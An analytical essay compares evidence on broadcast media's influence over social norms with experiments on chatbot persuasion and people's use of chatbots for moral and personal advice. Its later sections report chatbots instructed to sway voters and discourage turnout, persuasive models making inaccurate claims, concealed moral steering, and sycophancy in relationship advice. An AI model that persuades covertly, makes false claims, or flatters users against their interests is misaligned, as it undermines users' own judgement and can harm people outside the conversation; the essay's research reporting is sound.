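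Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, gives an example with ten equal groups of voters and seven news sources. Five groups use one website, but three of them follow three sources each and the other two follow four, so the website's attention share is (3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/4) / 10, or 15 percent. Only three groups watch a certain television channel, but two of them follow nothing else and the third follows one other source, so the channel's attention share is (1 + 1 + 1/2) / 10, or 25 percent.

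Prat then asks how far an owner could distort an election. Candidate B is better than candidate A, and a share σ of honest news items favours B. The owner controls sources with attention share a and reports only news that favours A. If each voter remembers a single item, it comes from the owner with probability a and always favours A. Otherwise it comes from an honest source and favours A with probability 1 − σ. A's share of the vote is therefore

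a + (1 − a)(1 − σ)

A can still win until this falls to one half, which happens when σ = 1 / (2(1 − a)). At that point the gap between the share of honest news favouring B and the share favouring A is 2σ − 1, which simplifies to

a / (1 − a)

Prat's index of media power is 0.33 for the television channel and 0.18 for the website. The channel's owner could get A elected even if two-thirds of the honest news favoured B. An owner with half of all attention could get anyone elected.

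In the United States in 2012, the index was 0.22 for News Corp, whose outlets included Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.15 for Comcast and 0.12 for Time Warner. These are upper limits, because the model assumes that voters never notice the bias or switch to another source. Using existing estimates of how much Fox News and newspapers had changed votes, Prat found that 91 percent of voters were immune and the figures were about ten times smaller. Even then, News Corp had a 9 percent chance of being able to swing a presidential election.

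Britain's competition authority also considered attention shares when Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky, according to *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, a 2020 essay by Prat published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sky had about 6 percent of attention to news, and Murdoch's newspapers about 3 percent. The authority recommended allowing the purchase only if Fox sold Sky News. The essay also reports surveys from 36 countries in which older people, people on low incomes and people who had not been to college tended to use fewer news sources, so a dominant source would have a larger share of their attention.

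Attention share doesn't separate a lack of rivals from the amount of exposure. Someone who watches one news bulletin a week and follows no other news gives that channel 100 percent of their attention, and so does someone who watches only that channel for five hours a day. If the effects of repeated exposure add up, the second person should be more affected. NTV had larger effects on retired people, who watched much more television than people with jobs, although retired people also differed in other ways. The surveys asked only about news, so they would have missed Brazil's telenovelas.

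### Monopolies that failed to persuade

People do not necessarily believe a broadcaster that has a monopoly. East Germans who could watch only their own state's television were less satisfied with the communist regime than those who also received Western channels, and more of them applied to leave the country. They had more children, as the government wanted, but perhaps only because they did not see the Western programmes that lowered births elsewhere.

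From 1933 the Nazis controlled German radio. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses differences in signal strength to estimate its effects. Propaganda increased antisemitic acts and denunciations of Jews, especially in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced them in places with little such history. This resembles the pattern in Ukraine, but no domestic station in Germany was broadcasting the other side, so the resistance must have come largely from listeners' existing views and the people around them.

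India's state broadcaster had no television competitors when it showed *Hum Log*, but many viewers admired the submissive wife whom the writers had meant as a warning. Persuasion depends partly on whether viewers trust the broadcaster and interpret the story as its makers intended, and a monopoly does not guarantee either.

A monopoly over one medium can also lose its audience to another. The state-owned company Gazprom took control of NTV in 2001, and within a few years the Russian government controlled every major national television channel. According to Re: Russia, a website that analyses Russian politics, 87 percent of people named television among their main news sources in the mid-2010s, but only 63 to 65 percent did in 2020 and 2021. Over the same period, the share naming news websites rose from about a third to between 42 and 45 percent.

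### Knowing that others heard

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe argued that public events and mass broadcasts have a power that private messages lack, because they create common knowledge. In his example, two colleagues are on a crowded bus when a friend outside shouts an invitation to both of them to get off for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other does. Even if both heard the invitation, each may stay on the bus for fear that the other did not hear it, or heard it but does not know that their colleague did too. If they catch each other's eye as the friend shouts, both can get off.

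Many norms work similarly. A villager may be willing to report a neighbour who beats his wife only if she expects others to back her up. Leaflets could convince every villager that reporting is right and still change nothing, because none would know the others had been convinced. A broadcast that everyone knows everyone heard could solve this problem without changing anyone's personal beliefs.

Chwe found that companies selling products that people want partly because others use them, such as computers, tended to advertise on the most popular American television programmes and to pay more per viewer. Chwe argues that they did so because viewers of these programmes know how many others are watching. However, popular programmes also reach people who watch little television, and advertisers may pay extra to reach them.

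Arias designed a more direct test in 2013 in San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in the Mexican state of Oaxaca. With UNESCO and a local organisation, Arias produced an audio drama of nearly an hour about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The village had a loudspeaker on the roof of the town hall, but steep slopes kept the sound from reaching some homes. This allowed Arias to compare four groups:

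- households outside the loudspeaker's range that received nothing
- households outside its range that received the drama on a CD, as a private preview
- households within range that could hear the public broadcast
- households within range that also received an invitation to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall

Over the next few days, interviewers questioned 340 people in 200 households. The table shows how the other groups differed from the households that received nothing. The first three rows are in standard deviations and the rest are in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5 percent level.

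| Outcome | Private CD | Loudspeaker | Loudspeaker and invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says violence against women is common in the village | −0.10 | +0.42* | +0.29 |
| Thinks the community sees it as a serious problem | −0.14 | +0.43* | +0.63* |
| Expects the next generation of men to be less violent | +0.17 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Would teach children that men should share the housework | −6 | +3 | +9 |
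| Would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife | −4 | +10 | +14* |
| Signed a petition for a support group | −3 | +1 | +16* |

The private CD had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, although every household that received one played it. The script stated that the people of Quialana believe beating women is wrong, so these listeners heard the same claim about the norm as everyone else. In the Saudi experiment, telling men what others thought did change behaviour, but those men had just seen their neighbours answer the question, which is stronger evidence than a claim in a drama. The CD result is also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the effect on what people thought the community believed runs from a fall of about 0.55 standard deviations to a rise of 0.27, so a modest effect is possible.

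The public broadcast changed the prescriptive norm. Arias calls the item in the first row a personal belief, but it is about whether violence happens in the village, so it is closer to a descriptive norm. People who heard the drama publicly came to think both that violence was common and that their neighbours objected to it. That may explain why they were, if anything, more pessimistic about the next generation. Arias raises another possibility, that they expected violent men to react badly if more women spoke out.

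Arias randomly assigned the CDs and invitations, but the hills determined which households were within range of the loudspeaker, which weakens the comparison between public and private listening. The two areas were similar on recorded characteristics of people and homes, and the results held among households within 300 metres of the town hall. However, the only evidence that attitudes had also been similar came from focus groups and conversations. If people within range had already been more critical of violence, the results would look much the same.

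Within range, where the invitations were random, the invitation's only clear effect was to raise the share of people who signed the petition by 15 percentage points. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, so if attending caused the whole increase, it would have had to make people roughly 60 points more likely to sign, which is hard to believe. The invitation itself may have made people surer that others were listening, as Arias suggests, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

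This is the best available test of common knowledge as a mechanism, but it covers one evening in one village, and participants gave their answers a few days later. Showing viewers of *MTV Shuga* in Nigeria that other young people agreed with its messages made no detectable difference, though HIV testing is a more private choice than reporting a violent husband.

### The end of the shared American audience

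Until the 1980s most Americans had a choice of three national networks, all of which showed the news in the early evening. The political scientist Markus Prior argued in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) that this produced an accidental audience for politics. Many people who would have preferred entertainment watched the news because nothing else was on, and learned something from it. Cable then spread from about a fifth of households in 1980 to most by the end of the century, so viewers who preferred entertainment could watch films or sport instead, and those who liked news could watch it all day.

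Prior's *News vs. Entertainment* (2005) used a survey of more than 2,000 Americans. Among people with cable television and internet access, those who preferred entertainment knew much less about politics than those who preferred news, and were less likely to vote. Among people with neither, preferences made little difference. More choice had therefore widened the gap in knowledge without necessarily changing the average. Because people choose whether to subscribe to cable, this is weaker evidence than a study based on terrain. But the Italian study of Mediaset, which did use terrain, also found that early access to entertainment channels left people less interested in politics.

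In Prior's account of polarisation, elections can become more partisan without anyone changing their mind. Suppose an electorate has 30 committed supporters of each of two parties and 40 people with weak preferences. If half of those 40 stop following politics and stop voting, the committed supporters go from 60 to 75 percent of voters. In a 2013 review, *Media and Political Polarization*, Prior found no firm evidence that partisan media had made ordinary Americans more partisan.

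The same reasoning may apply to social norms, though Prior did not test this. Viewers with three channels would sometimes see characters and ways of life they would not have chosen to watch, and could assume their neighbours had seen them too. Viewers with a hundred channels can avoid them, and know much less about what their neighbours are watching.

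## Experiments on chatbots and people's moral and political views

A chatbot's influence is easier to measure than a broadcaster's, because researchers can assign thousands of people at random to different conversations. Since 2023 they have done this mostly by telling a chatbot to argue for one side of a political question. A conversation of about ten minutes typically moves people's agreement with a policy by about 10 points out of 100, but it moves their preference between two US presidential candidates by only one or two points. The experiments measured people's own opinions, so they provide little evidence about social norms.

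### The first experiments

The earliest studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they used models several generations old. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, as in trolley dilemmas. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers then showed one of these answers to each of 767 Americans. Participants' judgements moved towards the answer they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Most thought they would have made the same judgement without reading it.

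Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. They argued for that side more often, and a survey afterwards showed that their opinions had also moved towards it.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 people discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. According to the Cornell University article *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a later study found that a chatbot's arguments also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert. People were therefore not simply deferring to a machine's authority.

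### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then chose the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and explained why. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, people placed themselves on the scale again.

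The table shows the difference between the two groups afterwards, adjusted for where people started. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

| Election | People in the experiment | Gap in points | Gap without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

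Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots that moved people in opposite directions, so one chatbot's average effect was about half the gap. That is roughly 5 points in Canada and Poland, and about 1.4 points in the United States if the two chatbots were equally effective.

The pro-Harris chatbot may have been more persuasive than the pro-Trump one. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Lin and colleagues' published tables fit this pattern. The gap between the two chatbot groups was about 3.7 points among people who leaned towards Trump by one standard deviation more than average, and about 2.1 points among those who leaned equally far towards Harris. But the difference is not large, and Lin and colleagues concluded only that the pro-Trump chatbot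 was no more effective than the other.

The comparison with television advertising also depends on which figure one uses. Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but that is the larger of the two shifts among opposing voters, whereas the advertising figures are averages across all viewers. The advertisements that Coppock and his colleagues tested moved ratings of a candidate by the equivalent of 1.25 points on a 100-point scale, about as far as the average American moved in the chatbot experiment.

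Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot raised Harris's share of voting intentions by 2.1 percentage points, and talking to the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's by 1.4 points. By comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. In their correspondence with reviewers, published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and his co-authors acknowledged that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of advertisements, particularly in the United States. An eight-minute conversation also takes far more of a voter's attention than an advertisement does.

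The researchers think American voters moved less because they already knew a lot about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. This matches Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaigns persuade few people late in a general election and more people on ballot measures. Lin and colleagues also tested a ballot measure, a 2024 proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. Among people without a strong view, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalisation, compared with opponents who had discussed whether cats are better than dogs.

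Drug legalisation is partly a moral question, and opinions changed more on the question under discussion than on related ones. In the group without a strong view, the gap was 8.9 points on whether drugs in general should be legal and 5.3 points on synthetic drugs. The 2.6-point gap on cannabis was not distinguishable from zero. One would expect this pattern if people were weighing particular arguments instead of revising a general principle.

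The American chatbots were also instructed to discourage opposing voters from voting, for example by pointing out that one vote makes no difference. Opponents' stated likelihood of voting did not fall, while the stated likelihood rose by about 2.5 points among people whose candidate the chatbot supported. Many Americans regard voting as a duty, and perhaps that norm is hard to change in eight minutes. The message was also confusing when, for example, a chatbot praised Trump to a Harris supporter and then recommended staying at home.

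### What made chatbots more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* the same week, reports a much larger set of experiments. Almost 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

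The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | +3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicted would be most persuasive (open models) | +2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.6 |
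| Giving the model information about the person | +0.4 |

Tailoring messages to each person, which many people feared would make AI persuasive, helped very little. In Poland, too, Lin and his co-authors found no reliable loss of persuasion when they told a chatbot to ignore what participants had said about themselves. The number of factual claims mattered more. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, and the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions emphasised facts.

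The evidence that facts cause the persuasion is good but not perfect, because the chatbots in Canada and Poland that were told not to use facts were also told not to use rational argument or critical thinking. A reviewer complained that this went well beyond leaving out facts. The experiments show that a chatbot persuades less when it can't use evidence or reasoning, but not how much each contributes.

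More persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. A model with web search rated 81 percent of over 466,000 claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, opinions moved 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed, but nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

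False claims do not seem to explain why these conversations changed people's views. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

Some people read a 200-word message by the same model instead of having a conversation with it. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message with one model and 52 percent more persuasive with another, so the fixed text achieved about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Replying to each person is an advantage that broadcasting lacks, but most of the effect did not depend on it.

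### Chatbots against people

Early models were about as persuasive as ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with experts. British participants exchanged messages with an AI or a person about one of ten policies. The expert persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers measured each effect against a non-political chat.

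| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13 to 14 |

For the coaching, debaters practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They went on to make 54 percent more factual claims, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI normally wrote nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers made it write about 50 words per reply and wait about 90 seconds, as the debaters did, it lost its whole advantage. That advantage apparently came from how much material it could supply, so a chatbot that speaks aloud at a human pace might be less persuasive,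 though the experiments used only text.

Each person heard from either a human or an AI, never both, so the results do not show which would win a debate between them.

The AI also raised more than three times as much real money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did. This is one of the few results about behaviour. Giving to charity is closer to a moral act than agreeing with a policy is, though someone may give without changing their view of what people ought to do.

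### What remained after a month

Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the American effect remained more than a month later. They compared how far each person's answer had moved from the original one straight after the conversation and again at the later date. The ratio of the later change to the immediate change was 0.34, where 1 would mean that every immediate change had lasted. It was 0.25 when they assumed that the 16 percent of people who did not return had gone back to their original view.

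This method gives more precise estimates but loses part of the benefit of random assignment. Someone who changed their mind just from thinking about the election for eight minutes would count towards the lasting effect. The simple comparison between people assigned to the Harris and Trump chatbots suggests that about a quarter of the effect on candidate preference remained, though it's possible that none did. The researchers reasonably argue that their follow-up was too small for this comparison to detect an effect that had shrunk so much.

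The British evidence is firmer. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month, and both figures were clearly different from zero. Participants had already been debriefed by then, which may have weakened the effect.

The effects of campaign advertisements fade within days, so a political message that keeps a third of its effect after a month has lasted a long time. The effect of the conspiracy dialogues lasted longer and did not seem to fade at all in two months. Lin and his co-authors found no clear sign that people who followed election news closely lost more of the effect, as might be expected if the news had drowned out the chatbot's message. People who remembered something of the conversation did not reliably keep more of the effect either. This would fit Hill and colleagues' idea that a judgement can outlast the memory of the message, but the estimates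 are too uncertain to confirm it.

### Opinions but not norms

None of these experiments measured perceived norms. Krügel's team asked whether an act was right, Jakesch's team asked for opinions about social media, and Costello's team measured belief in a theory. Lin's team asked about candidates, voting and feelings towards parties or their voters, and the British researchers asked how far participants agreed with a policy. None of them asked participants to estimate how many of their neighbours agreed, as Bursztyn's team did in Saudi Arabia.

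One of the eight persuasion strategies in the large British study did use norms, telling the model to show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agreed with the position. This worked less well than giving information. A chatbot's claim that others agree is weak evidence of what they think, much like the claim about the village in Arias's audio drama. But because the study did not measure what participants thought others believed, it is unclear whether the message failed to change the perceived norm or changed it without affecting opinions.

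Appeals to moral values did even worse. Telling a model to connect the position to the person's core values made it less persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. In Burkina Faso, a radio campaign corrected mistaken beliefs about contraception without changing how many children women wanted. Chatbots may similarly change people's opinions about policies by changing their factual beliefs, without changing their values. The experiments are consistent with this, but they did not track values separately.

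The measure closest to a social effect is how people felt about the other side. In Poland, people who talked to a chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal candidate, rated his voters about 5 points more warmly than people who talked to a chatbot supporting his opponent did. In the United States, there was no such difference in feelings towards Democrats or Republicans.

### Paid participants and one-sided conversations

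The researchers recruited participants from online panels and paid them, so almost everyone read and answered the chatbot's messages. People who join such studies may also be more open to a chatbot than other people are. The British participants could have left after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held their attention. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI outside a study.

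Participants may not have been on their guard. In the American election experiment, according to the study's supplement, the researchers told people that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and revealed its instructions only at the debriefing. A summary by Nature Asia, however, describes the voters in the election experiments as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. People might have resisted a chatbot that openly worked for a campaign, so the results could overstate what such a chatbot would achieve. This concern applies less to ordinary assistants, because people who ask them for advice do not usually expect persuasion either.

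Each participant also talked to only one side's chatbot, which gave that chatbot something like the monopoly that Lazarsfeld and Merton thought would strengthen propaganda. If everyone had talked to both, the two chatbots' effects in Canada and Poland would have roughly cancelled out, since they were almost equal. One side would need a better chatbot or more conversations to gain an advantage.

### Ordinary use and converging views

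The persuasion experiments measured how much chatbots can change people's views in one or a few short conversations when instructed to do so. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and most of the time the chatbot has no such instructions. The experiments did not follow people through weeks or months of this ordinary use, so they don't directly estimate how much an assistant shifts the views of someone who consults it every day.

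These experiments also can't show whether users' opinions converge, because the researchers randomised which side a chatbot took, partly to avoid shifting opinion overall. But their results suggest what would happen if one chatbot took the same side with everyone. In the large British study, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. If half of the participants initially disagreed, the other half must have moved about 3.6 points. Someone who started at 30 and someone who started at 70 would then end up at about 45 and 74, narrowing the gap between them from 40 points to 28. Part of this narrowing happens because people who already agree have less room to move.

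Such convergence depends on the chatbot being consistent. The ChatGPT that Krügel and his colleagues tested gave contradictory answers to the same moral question, so it would have pushed its users in different directions. A model that always gave the same answer would push them all the same way, even if nobody intended it to persuade. Jakesch's writing assistant is the closest experimental example, because it influenced people through the words it suggested while they were busy with something else. However, its makers deliberately gave it an opinion, and each person used it for a single short task.

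## Which features of broadcasting a chatbot keeps, strengthens or lacks

In the persuasion experiments, people talked to a chatbot for about ten minutes on a subject the researchers chose. The influence of ordinary use also depends on how many people use chatbots, how often they ask about right and wrong, and how a chatbot differs from a radio or television station. The broadcast studies suggest which of these differences should strengthen or weaken a chatbot's influence on norms.

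### Users and market shares

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use the company's products each week, most of them presumably ChatGPT users. Google's Gemini app has more than 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Both audiences are more than ten times the size of a typical Brazilian telenovela's, but the telenovela's viewers came back evening after evening, while Gemini's total includes people who open it only once in a month. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* explains that Google also counted people who use the app anywhere in its range of products.

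Estimates of each chatbot's market share differ because they measure different things. The analytics firm Similarweb counts website visits, and its figures appear in its *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) and, for October, in Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) gives another firm's estimates for mobile apps. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that combines websites and apps.

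| What is counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, June 2025 | 76% | under 9% | 2% |
| Website visits, May 2026 | 53% | 27–28% | 9% |
| Website visits, seven largest chatbots, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% |
| Mobile apps, early 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | – |
| Website and app sessions, six chatbots, September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% |

The last row is probably the best guide to influence, because many people use chatbots mainly through apps. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* found that website-only counts had missed at least three-quarters of all use. OpenAI has said people spend four times as long in ChatGPT as in all other AI apps combined, which implies an 80 percent share, though the company has reason to choose a flattering measure.

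Graphite estimates that ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September, or about 51 per weekly user, which is between one and two a day. Each rival had less than a tenth of the 76 billion total. Gemini's billion monthly users must therefore have averaged fewer than eight sessions each, unless many of them used it in ways that Graphite did not count.

### Conversations about how to live

Few of these sessions concern personal or moral questions. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) examined 10,000 opening requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. Only 92 (0.9 percent) asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values. But WildChat's users are not typical, because power users dominate it, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The conversations also used GPT-3.5 Turbo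 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a higher figure. In 6 percent of about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, in March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives. More than half of these conversations were about health or careers, and 12 percent were about relationships. The count excluded requests for opinions on general questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong.

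If 6 percent of ChatGPT sessions included a request for personal guidance, the average user would ask for it about three times a month. At WildChat's rate, it would be about once every two months. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45 percent of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot about personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12 percent said they never did. But these participants were heavy users, 43 percent of whom used chatbots several times a day.

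People also seem to confide in chatbots more as they gain experience. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, all of whom did paid work online and most of whom were young. They compared each person's first three active months with the last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. Nearly all the expressive conversations that one of the researchers read also contained a request. One Indian user described a long-distance relationship and then asked a question about a prescriptive norm, whether the age gap was acceptable in India.

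Users rarely leave moral judgement entirely to a chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Users systematically left moral judgements to the AI in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues assume in a similar calculation, this would happen in at least 10,000 of them. Milder cases are more common. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1 percent of those on software. These rates are approximate, because the classifier usually came within one level of a human's rating but the scale had only four levels.

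### Rival sources

The broadcast studies found large effects where a station had few rivals, as Globo did in Brazil. ChatGPT may account for four-fifths of the time people spend with chatbots, but its users also hear about moral questions from friends, family, television and social media. Its share of their attention on most of these questions must be far lower than that, so the broadcast evidence suggests a weaker effect than Globo's on subjects people already discuss elsewhere.

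The effect may be stronger on questions that people ask nobody else. Anthropic found that 22 percent of the people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned having sought help elsewhere. Others may have sought it without mentioning it, but some told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. The chatbot had close to a monopoly on the advice those people received on that question.

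Competition between chatbots is a weaker safeguard than their market shares suggest. The marketing agency Salience estimates that ChatGPT has 494 million users, Gemini 310 million and Claude 86 million. Only 29 million people use all three, so few can be comparing answers across them. The answers may not differ much anyway. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite research by Tao and colleagues (2024), which found that models lean towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, though it tested only OpenAI's models. If rival models share this leaning, a user who switches between them hears no opposing side, and the market is more like a single station than like Russian television after NTV arrived.

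### The same values behind many answers

A chatbot's replies vary, but their common features come from training. Anthropic, for example, had Claude write two replies to each of many invented relationship problems, and had a second copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave. One document can therefore influence the replies that millions of people receive.

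The more consistent a chatbot's replies are, the more it resembles a broadcast. Suppose a share q of its answers on some question lean one way, the rest lean the other way, and all are equally persuasive. The opposing answers partly cancel out, leaving q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, of the influence of a perfectly consistent chatbot. This net lean is 10 percent if q is 0.55, 50 percent if q is 0.75 and 90 percent if q is 0.95. The ChatGPT that Krügel and colleagues tested in 2023 argued for both sides of the same dilemma, so its net lean would have been near zero.

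Broadcasters can strongly favour a norm without planning to, as the small families in Globo's novelas showed. A chatbot could do so through what it leaves out. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) uses everyday questions about guilt, forgiveness and family conflict from WildChat to study whether models recognise that religion may be relevant when the user has not mentioned it. A model that seldom did would present secular advice as normal, to believers as well as everyone else. The broadcast evidence therefore suggests that a chatbot would influence a norm as strongly as a station does where its answers are consistent and hardly at all where they are not, so each norm would have to be checked separately.

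### A private conversation

A chatbot's replies are private, and the broadcast evidence suggests this weakens their effect on norms. In Arias's study, an audio drama had no detectable effect on Mexican villagers who heard it alone on a CD. Chatbot users are in the same position, because even if a million of them receive the same advice on the same day, none learns that the others did.

A chatbot could still change people's idea of a norm without a shared event. People can ask it directly what others accept, as the Indian user did, and its answer could change their idea of the norm if they believe it, although a chatbot's answer is weaker evidence than the figures in the Saudi experiment. People may also come to assume that everyone they know consults the same chatbot, which would give its answers some of the standing of a popular programme.

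A chatbot's words can also reach people who never talked to it. Sharma and colleagues describe users who repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages, received exact wording and instructions on when to send it, and appeared to use the text unchanged. Some users later regretted sending such messages, saying things like "it wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. The person who received the message, or the relative who lost contact, felt the effect without seeing the conversation. Broadcast researchers would call this a spillover, and the chat records don't measure its size.

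### Advice instead of stories

Chatbots can write fiction, but people who want guidance from them mostly get advice rather than stories. The lack of a story probably matters little, since Rahmani and colleagues found that dramas were not reliably more persuasive than factual messages with the same content. The lack of characters may matter more, because Brazilian women in their thirties could compare themselves with a heroine of about their own age, whereas a chatbot has no marriage or children to imitate.

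Advice may work for a different reason. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's recommendation swayed people facing a moral dilemma whether or not it came with an argument. The proposed explanation is that people find a dilemma burdensome and accept any advice that relieves them of it. In the British experiments, chatbots that supplied more facts were more persuasive, but those experiments concerned government policies, where a new fact can reasonably change someone's mind. Facts are of little use in deciding whether to sacrifice one person to save five.

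*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) goes further, as its title indicates. Its chatbot was instructed to restate the person's own reasons before offering a new perspective, and not to reveal the direction in which it was steering them. The study is therefore evidence about deliberate, concealed persuasion, which ordinary assistants are not usually instructed to attempt. The broadcast evidence cannot show whether a chatbot's everyday advice influences people more or less than broadcasting does, because no station could answer a listener who was about to make a decision.

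### Replies written for one person

A chatbot can respond to objections, which a station cannot. In the British experiments, tailoring added almost nothing, but conversation was more persuasive than a written message, which suggests that a chatbot has a stronger effect per contact than a broadcast. However, the people who heard *Musekeweya* in Paluck's trial discussed it with their neighbours, which could affect the norm as well as each person's opinion.

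Personalisation could also keep a chatbot from moving all its users toward the same norms. Researchers are trying to align models with each user's own values, as in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*. A chatbot that gave religious advice to religious users and secular advice to the rest might be more persuasive to both groups, but it would not bring them closer together.

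### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. Anthropic found it in 9 percent of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Relationships were the subject of 12 percent of these conversations, and so of about a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical case, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back.

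Companies can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7 continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. When discussing relationships, it was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. A Claude model graded the responses, so these figures are better for comparing versions than for judging how much sycophancy there is.

Training may also push the other way, because developers often use people's ratings of replies to guide it. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with at least a moderate risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions received more than the usual share of approving ratings. They also tested a model that companies use to score replies during training, and it sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score.

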